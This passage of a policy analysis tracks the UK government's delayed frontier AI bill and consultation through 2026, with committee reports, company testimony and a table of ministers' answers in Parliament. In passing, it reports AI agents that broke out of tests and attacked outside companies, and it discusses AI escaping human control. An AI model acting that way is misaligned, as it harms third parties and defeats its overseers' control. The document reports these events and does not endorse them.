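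There was still no consultation on 4 December 2026. Officials should have been working normally again well before then according to the most optimistic of these estimates, but the other two place that date within the expected period of disruption. The reorganisation is therefore a reasonable explanation for a few months of silence after July, but a weaker one as more time passes.

The reorganisation does not explain the earlier delay. DSIT was responsible for the bill for all but six days of the two years after Kyle promised to consult "shortly", and it consulted on several other subjects in that time. The reorganisation cannot have stopped the reported review either, if the Guardian's sources were right that the work had already lapsed under Starmer. At most, it made the review harder to restart by scattering the people who knew about it.

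A department's policies can survive its abolition. The ban on social media for under-16s was also a DSIT policy that still needed Parliament's approval in July. Within nine days of Burnham taking office, Ball reported that the culture department would take it through. Nobody in the government had said by then which department would do the same for a law on frontier AI.

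## September to December 2026: where the bill and the consultation stand

On 7 September 2026, seven weeks after Burnham took office, his government published an update on its AI work that lists no frontier AI bill. *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq that month, also reported no movement on the promised bill under the new Prime Minister. But the subject was getting harder to ignore. OpenAI's agents had attacked real companies during the summer, and in the same week as the update, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

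Members of both Houses were already proposing their own laws. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that ministers could order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. A spokesperson said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026).

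More than 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to ban it, but Mondaq's lawyers thought the bill unlikely to progress far without government support. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that ministers did not think a ban was the right approach.

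Neither proposal was the frontier AI bill, so a minister could reject both and still want to make testing compulsory. But the government's alternative was vaguer than anything Kyle had offered. Officials told LBC they were exploring whether "further targeted interventions" might be needed, although Labour had decided in 2024 that a law was needed. They added that any measures would have to be proportionate.

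### Mandatory testing at the United Nations

Later in September Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" on frontier AI. He planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to get countries to agree a single set of principles and standards. Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, also reported that UK officials had told AI firms they expected full visibility of new models, and that developers faced the threat of legislation to ensure transparency.

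That threat was the nearest Burnham's government came that autumn to promising a frontier law, and no bill followed. The manifesto had gone much further, pledging to bind the companies whether or not they co-operated. The threat also concerned transparency, which a company might satisfy by handing over information instead of the model. Anthropic had reportedly already declined to submit one of its models to AISI before release, which is the sort of refusal such a threat would be meant to address.

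At the same time, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, were supporting a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Britain did not sign, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. This is more revealing than the refusal in Paris in February 2025, when ministers could object that the text was too vague, because the new declaration asked for roughly what press accounts had expected Kyle's bill to do.

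Darren Jones, who had served in Starmer's Cabinet, urged Burnham to sign and suggested why he hadn't. Jones wrote that AISI has special access to American models, "which is partly why" the government would want to stay in step with the United States. Burnham's remarks were consistent with this explanation. Before meeting Trump, he said he wanted to assure him that Britain would look for a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and embracing AI without more guardrails.

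Jones is a named former minister, so his view deserves more weight than the retellings of anonymous briefings in 2025. But he was reasoning about a government he did not belong to, and about a declaration rather than the bill. He also thought Britain could sign the declaration and then broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply it. He suggests a more specific motive than a general wish to please Trump. While testing is voluntary, AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies, and a minister might hesitate to risk losing it.

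### Narayan's copyright argument

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model".

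John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", as Breese reports. A developer may lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed, but training requires enormous quantities of text and images, and the cost of getting the rights makes this difficult. A developer that trains on unlicensed work can infringe copyright but is unlikely to commit a crime, so stopping it depends on the copyright owners suing.

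Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the nearest thing to a test case, a lawsuit in which the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence the training had taken place in the UK, and it dropped the claim about training.

The Getty case shows a bigger problem with Narayan's argument than the one about criminal law. Copyright restricts where a company can train a model, but the frontier AI bill was about testing models before release. People in Britain can use models trained abroad, and AISI already tests American ones. Even if nobody could lawfully build a frontier model in Britain, ministers would need a separate law to make companies submit their models for testing.

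His remark was aimed at calls to ban superintelligence, so it isn't a direct refusal of the 2024 bill. But in 2025 ministers had wanted to change copyright law through the planned AI bill, and now the AI minister was citing existing copyright law as a reason for doing without a bill.

### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

Narayan sounded readier to legislate in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will use every power at our disposal," he said. "We will legislate wherever necessary." He immediately added that ministers would not "look to law alone" but also to Britain's scientists and institutions (transcript in Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

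Narayan explained this emphasis with a story about factories. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors at first for thousands of mills. He drew the lesson that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws.

That is true, but AISI has the opposite problem. The mills had laws before they had inspectors. In 2026 Britain has more than a hundred technical experts at AISI, by Narayan's count, but no law that obliges a company to give them access, so on his own account of the history, legislation is what Britain lacks.

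The measures under consideration mostly concerned defence against attacks. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) lists stronger legal protections, ways to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, and wider use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. Two pilot schemes had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 such weaknesses. Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like a recent one on Australian healthcare systems.

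Identifying incidents could lead to a law requiring developers to report them. "Stronger legal protections" could mean almost anything. Neither came with a date or a consultation, and the only bill Woollacott mentions is one on cyber-security that was already in the Lords.

The day after the speech, Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, confirmed to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the whole testing regime was voluntary for the moment. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, also acknowledged to MPs that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Whatever powers Narayan meant, they did not include the main one Labour had proposed to create.

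### Companies that asked for rules

By then some of the companies were asking for a law themselves. In mid-September Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy in Europe, said it supported stricter British rules for the handful of firms, OpenAI included, that build the most powerful systems. He urged the government to act while there was a political opening, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*. OpenAI wanted start-ups working on weaker systems left out. (Its call of 9 September, reported in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, was for mandatory rules in the United States.)

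OpenAI was asking for a law with almost exactly the scope Labour had promised in 2024. If ministers had held the bill back mainly because they feared driving OpenAI away, this should have removed most of their reason for doing so, but they did not revive it.

OpenAI, one of the most important AI companies, had already publicly supported legislation on 23 September 2024, five months before a Labour source told the Guardian that ministers feared making Britain less attractive to such companies. Brittany Smith, then OpenAI's head of UK policy, said at the Labour conference, "We've been super clear that we're in favour of legislation" (UKTN, 2024).

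This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. A company can favour legislation and still object to a particular duty. Smith spoke of laws that would "incentivise" safety, which is weaker than making testing compulsory. OpenAI also had reasons to look responsible in 2026, since its agents had just attacked other companies and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its September statement, it promised voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", so it was not relying on a British bill.

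Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence alongside OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 October, and Infobae reports a clear split between the companies. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory because voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious and wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Asked directly whether he supported a mandatory framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors.

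Sherman's answer is close to what ministers had been saying for a year. A government worried about investment could still point to Google and Meta, and it might care especially about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But by late 2026 that worry can no longer rest on the idea that AI companies as a group would reject binding rules.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, told Wired that the hearing was meant to expose the companies' differences and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He had made up his mind before the committee reported, though the officials' admissions about AISI do not depend on his view. Duff Gordon gave MPs some evidence in favour of self-regulation, saying that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’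 on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision was responsible, but OpenAI made it alone and by its own standards.

### Two committees ask for a bill

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Sobel and drawn from both Houses, had asked for legislation. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its members were mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions that AI helps to make. They had heard about the profiling of prisoners, face recognition in public places and sexualised deepfakes.

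The Joint Committee on Human Rights' bill would have been far broader than Labour's. It would have sorted AI systems by risk across the whole economy and placed heavier duties on the riskier ones. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the committee also wanted to prohibit some uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details. The bill would have covered frontier AI too. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, members pointed out that regulators could not prevent the release of a dangerous system and that AISI had no statutory power.

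The government replied in November. According to SCL, it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, and said it would keep the existing framework under review.

Ministers could reject this bill and still keep their own, because Labour had never promised a law covering everything from prisons to job applications. Their answer on AISI came closer to withdrawing the 2024 plan than anything else they said that autumn. Kyle, Jones and Vallance had all said that the frontier AI bill would put the institute on a statutory footing, but by November 2026 the government would not commit to that even when a parliamentary committee asked for it.

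Sobel accused the government of lacking urgency. He said a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving industry meant noticing the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

On 18 November Byrne's committee published its own report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and its report lists ten weaknesses in the present safeguards. Several concern the subject of the 2024 bill. The state has no statutory power to access models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and companies don't have to report incidents or near misses. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but according to SCL's summary, each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

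The committee wants to go well beyond Kyle's bill, with a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend a service already in use. If a minister published Kyle's bill now, some MPs would probably call it inadequate. The delay may therefore have made the original plan harder to revive, because ministers would have to argue over powers they never proposed.

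Byrne's committee also used the government's favourite argument, economic growth, against it. The committee calculated that AI could leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but said firms would adopt AI with more confidence if they trusted the safeguards. Kyle had made a similar case for his own proposals in 2024. The government normally has two months to answer a committee, so its reply is due around 18 January 2027.

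### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of Commons committees question the Prime Minister. That evening, Downing Street published his two-page letter to the chairs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). He had just learned of a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had enabled, and AISI had briefed him in writing on the growing risks.

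His main worry was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, AISI remained "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

He proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

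- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20 to agree these as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

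The second and third guardrails overlap with the frontier AI bill, because independent experts can only be sure of checking a developer's work if the developer is required to let them. Burnham did not propose such a requirement. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Its account mentions neither an AI bill nor a consultation.

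Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would make services such as health, energy and water meet tougher security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it would also cover data centres. These duties fall mostly on organisations that attackers might target, rather than on the companies that build AI models, which were the subject of the 2024 promise. The Budget had also put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI and strengthening defences, but ministers would not make the tests compulsory.

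The next day Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "Principles are not laws" and reminded viewers of the manifesto. That is fair, though principles can come before a law. If the G20 agreed that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, Britain would have a good reason to legislate for it, but Burnham has not said he would do so.

### Postponement or replacement

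In late 2026, ministers said they would use their existing powers, legislate where they found a need, and seek international agreement because no country could deal with AI alone. They no longer talked about refining proposals or finishing the copyright talks, the official reasons given in 2024 and 2025.

The argument that existing powers are enough is the weakest. It works for deepfakes, where Narayan could point to a ban he had brought in, but not for testing frontier models, since AISI's director had told MPs that the institute could not stop a release.

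Acting case by case is more reasonable, but it should have led ministers towards a frontier law by the autumn. Kendall had said in March that she would act where AI was causing problems, and since then developers' own agents had broken out of tests and attacked outsiders. Ministers may have thought better cyber-security was the right answer to those attacks. Stronger defences make a hospital safer whoever built the model that attacks it, including a developer in a country that British law can't reach, which is a reason to have a cyber-security law as well as a frontier law.

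International agreement is the most serious of the three reasons. Narayan said in October that companies were distributing increasingly capable models openly, so Britain could not be "an isolated island". A rule that binds only some developers does leave gaps, and Vallance had argued against acting alone in February 2025. But the G20 usually works by consensus, and the United States is a member. Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. If Britain waits for the G20 before it legislates, it gives the United States something close to a veto over a Labour manifesto pledge. Byrne's committee told ministers that seeking international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

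Waiting for the Manchester summit would also probably delay the bill until the session after the one opening in May 2027. Departments would usually have bid for a place in the 2027 session in July or August 2026, when Burnham was breaking up DSIT, though a department could still make a late bid. The next general election is due by August 2029.

For now, ministers have replaced the 2024 promise with a conditional one, and the bill no longer has an agreed purpose or even a rough date. In 2024 Labour said it would bind the most powerful developers and would consult on how. In 2026 it said it would legislate if that proved necessary, which reopened the question of whether to legislate at all. Ministers have not formally dropped the pledge, and the threat of legislation in September suggests they want to keep the option, but they have no current commitment to introduce Kyle's bill.

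### The position in early December

The government had still not published the consultation that Kyle promised in July 2024 or set a new date for it. The last deadline, "later this year", passed at the end of 2025. The government had published no draft bill, had introduced neither a frontier AI bill nor a comprehensive one, and had not committed to introducing either in the next session. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence did not fulfil the promise, because it was a backbencher's proposal that ministers opposed.

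But Burnham's view was changing quickly. Khan recalls that he had needed persuading to give AI a Cabinet minister, yet four months later he was chairing a Cabinet committee on it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, published in early December, suggests on that basis that his timetable "could shift dramatically". The reply to Byrne's committee in January will be the first formal sign of whether his new concern extends to a bill.

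## What ministers told Parliament when asked for a date

MPs and peers repeatedly asked about the bill and the consultation. Ministers gave a deadline of the end of 2025 four times between 29 April and 7 July that year, and they missed it. In their other replies they gave no date.

The table lists twenty exchanges in which someone asked whether or when the bill or consultation would come, or a minister commented on timing unprompted. Most come from a keyword search of websites that republish Hansard and written answers, not from Parliament's own database, so there are probably others. The search barely covered August to December 2026, so the lack of later entries does not mean ministers stopped answering. The search also found two questions without their replies, one from a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 and an undated one in which Lord Holmes suggested September for the consultation paper.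 The table leaves out evidence to select committees.

| Date | Who asked | Who answered | Words on timing | Date or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Jul 2024 | An MP | Clark | "consult publicly" before legislating | Neither |
| 18 Sep 2024 | A peer | A DSIT minister | "will be consulting" | Neither |
| 14 Oct 2024 | An MP | Clark | "shortly" | Neither |
| 15 Jan 2025 | Sir John Hayes | Clark | None | Neither |
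| 10 Feb 2025 | Holmes, Viscount Camrose | Vallance | "in due course" | No date; still refining proposals |
| 31 Mar 2025 | An MP | Clark | "in due course" | No date; still refining proposals |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Holmes, Camrose | Vallance | "later this year" | End of 2025; still refining proposals |
| 22 May 2025 | Bayo Alaba | Kyle | Programme is for the King and the Leader of the House | Neither |
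| 5 Jun 2025 | A peer | A DSIT minister | "hope to launch" it "before the end of the year" | End of 2025; still refining proposals |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Sir John Whittingdale | Bryant | "As soon as we have legislative proposals" | No date; implies no proposals yet |
| 25 Jun 2025 | Olney | A DSIT minister | None; had not heard the question | Neither |
| 2 Jul 2025 | A peer | Vallance | "later this year" | End of 2025; still refining proposals |
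| 7 Jul 2025 | An MP | Clark | "later this year" | End of 2025; no reason |
| 21 Jul 2025 | Holmes | Vallance | "in due course" | No date; wrong to rush |
| By Sep 2025 | Olney | DSIT | None | Neither |
| 17 Nov 2025 | Holmes, Lord Clement-Jones | Lloyd | "cannot confirm the timing" | No date; copyright talks unfinished |
| 19 Jan 2026 | An MP | Narayan | "does not speculate" | No date; cites convention |
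| 26 Jan 2026 | Clement-Jones | Lloyd | "should and when" | No date; cites convention |
| 20 May 2026 | Liberal Democrat spokesperson | Narayan | None | Neither |
| 16 Jul 2026 | A peer | A minister | "we will legislate where we need to" | Neither |

### From "shortly" to "should and when"

At first ministers treated the consultation as certain and left only its date open. The day before Kyle's written statement of July 2024, Clark told an MP that the government would consult on the details "before legislation is brought forward", according to Parallel Parliament. A peer received much the same answer in September. In October Clark used Kyle's word, "shortly". It appears nowhere else in the table, although the government repeated it in its January 2025 reply to the technology committee.

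That same month Sir John Hayes asked whether Kyle would bring forward proposals on AI safety. Clark restated the manifesto commitment without mentioning a consultation, but Hayes had not asked about one (Parallel Parliament).

On 10 February 2025, the day before Vallance told MPs there was no bill, Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, asked what Vallance could say to show "that there is actually a plan". Vallance replied that ministers were refining their proposals and looked forward to "engaging extensively in due course", according to Hansard (2025). On 31 March Clark used "in due course" for the consultation itself (Parallel Parliament).

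Ministers then became more definite for a while. On 29 April Vallance told Holmes, "We will launch a consultation later this year" (Hansard (2025)). This set a deadline of the end of the year, two months before the written answers of July. Camrose asked for the scope, timing and purpose of the legislation, and Vallance offered "an indication of the scope". The legislation would cover artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and other "cutting-edge AI", and leave everything else to existing regulators. So the consultation planned that spring was still about frontier AI.

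In early June a minister from Kyle's department weakened the promise slightly, telling peers that the government "hoped" to launch the consultation by the end of the year. In July Vallance and Clark repeated the deadline without that qualification. On 21 July Holmes asked in the Lords when ministers would publish the consultation and when they expected to introduce a bill. Vallance no longer gave a deadline, saying the government was "preparing a consultation" and would "update Parliament in due course" (Hansard, 2025). In Computer Weekly's *AI legislation in the UK*, Holmes wrote that the answer "did not move us on much, if at all".

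Vallance left out the end-of-2025 deadline even though Holmes had asked him for a date, and no later reply in the table mentions it. He may have forgotten to repeat it. If he was backing away from it, he did so about six weeks before Kendall replaced Kyle, so the reshuffle can't have been the reason.

Olney got even less from a written question. She wrote in PoliticsHome in September 2025 that she had asked when Kyle planned "to publish a consultation on the regulation of frontier AI systems". The reply she quoted was about departments "working proactively with regulators" and did not mention a consultation or a date. She did not say when she received the reply, but Clark gave another MP the same two sentences on 14 July, according to Parallel Parliament. Officials had probably reused a standard paragraph on AI regulation.

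By January 2026 the deadline had passed. When it passed, DSIT was collecting views on AI through its call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, which ran from 21 October to 7 January (Parallel Parliament). Narayan did not mention a consultation when replying on 19 January to an MP who had asked for the bill's timetable (Parallel Parliament).

A week later Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that in eighteen months the government had produced neither the consultation nor a draft bill. Lloyd did not acknowledge the missed deadline. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she said she would keep peers updated "should and when we bring forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation". This showed more plainly than her reference to "any consultations" in November that the government might not consult at all. The King's Speech that left the bill out was still more than three months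 away.

Neither the May nor the July 2026 reply mentions the consultation. Hansard's *AI Regulation Bill* records a Labour peer asking in the June debate why the policy had been "dropped in favour of a weaker approach". Ministers still used the word "shortly" that month, but they were referring to the details of the Regulating for Growth Bill.

### The reasons they gave

Only one question in the table was directly about why ministers were late. On 25 June 2025 Olney reminded the Commons that Kyle had said "shortly", mentioned reports that the consultation would not come until summer 2026, and asked the minister to "confirm why there has been a delay". MPs were cheering the shadow Chancellor's arrival at the time, and the minister said he had not heard her and would write to her, according to Hansard's *Topical Questions*. Olney's article that September mentions no explanation from him.

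Ministers mentioned other reasons in passing but never presented them as the cause of a delay. From February to July 2025 they said they were refining their proposals. In July Vallance added that it would be wrong to rush, and in November Lloyd said it was premature to decide on legislation before the copyright talks had finished.

Bryant's reply of 25 June implied that there were no proposals yet (Parallel Parliament), but a week later Vallance was "continuing to refine" them (Parallel Parliament). Bryant may have meant that there were no finished proposals. Otherwise, ministers in the same department disagreed about whether any proposals existed.

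No minister blamed the delay on Washington or a fear of losing investment in any of the twenty exchanges. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AI companies had made representations about the "content or timing" of the bill. Narayan replied that the government engages with AI companies, academics and civil society groups (Parallel Parliament), but did not say whether any company had asked for a delay.

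Ministers also changed their argument. In February 2025 Lord Patel asked Vallance what existing rules failed to cover. Vallance said that existing regulators and the data bill dealt with the rest, "leaving frontier model control as the unregulated area". When Holmes asked about the bill in November, Lloyd told him that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Narayan gave a similar answer the following January.

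Parliament had passed no law on frontier models in between, so the gap Vallance described remained. Ministers had stopped treating it as a reason to legislate and never told Parliament why.

### A promise without a legal deadline

Ministers could give answers like these without breaking any law. Manifesto pledges and lines in the King's Speech don't create legal duties, and no Act set a date for this consultation that a court could enforce. A minister who promised it "later this year" and missed that deadline could expect awkward questions and some bad publicity.

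When asked about copyright, Clark gave a fixed date only for a document required by law. In summer 2025 an MP asked when DSIT would respond to its copyright consultation. Clark said on 4 July that the response would come "in due course", but in the same answer she pointed to a progress report that the new Data (Use and Access) Act required by a fixed date (Parallel Parliament).

Ministers seem to have met the Act's main reporting duty. One of them told the Lords in July 2026 that the government had set out its approach to copyright in March, the month the full report was due (Parallel Parliament). But the Act required only reports, and beyond those she offered only a plan to take the issues forward "over the summer and beyond". A similar duty on frontier AI would probably have forced ministers to publish something by now, but it might not have produced a bill.

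### The case for not naming a date

Ministers have a respectable reason for refusing to say when a bill will come. A department needs Cabinet agreement on both the policy and the parliamentary time. A minister who names a session too early commits colleagues who may still disagree, and encourages companies to plan around a law that may never appear. When Lloyd and Narayan said the government does not speculate about future sessions, they were following the rule in the Cabinet Office's guide.

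None of the replies quoted in the table includes "when parliamentary time allows", the phrase the guide reserves for bills whose policy has been agreed by the minister's colleagues. Its absence is only weak evidence that they never agreed the policy for this bill, because ministers don't always follow the guide's wording.

The convention is a much weaker excuse for saying nothing about the consultation, because a consultation needs no place in the programme. In November Lloyd gave a rough date for the digital identity consultation in the same short exchange in which she declined to give Holmes one for AI. Vallance and Clark had also given a deadline for the AI consultation earlier that year. Some caution is understandable, since colleagues would normally have to clear the paper before publication, but the convention did not prevent ministers from setting a new deadline after they missed that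 one.
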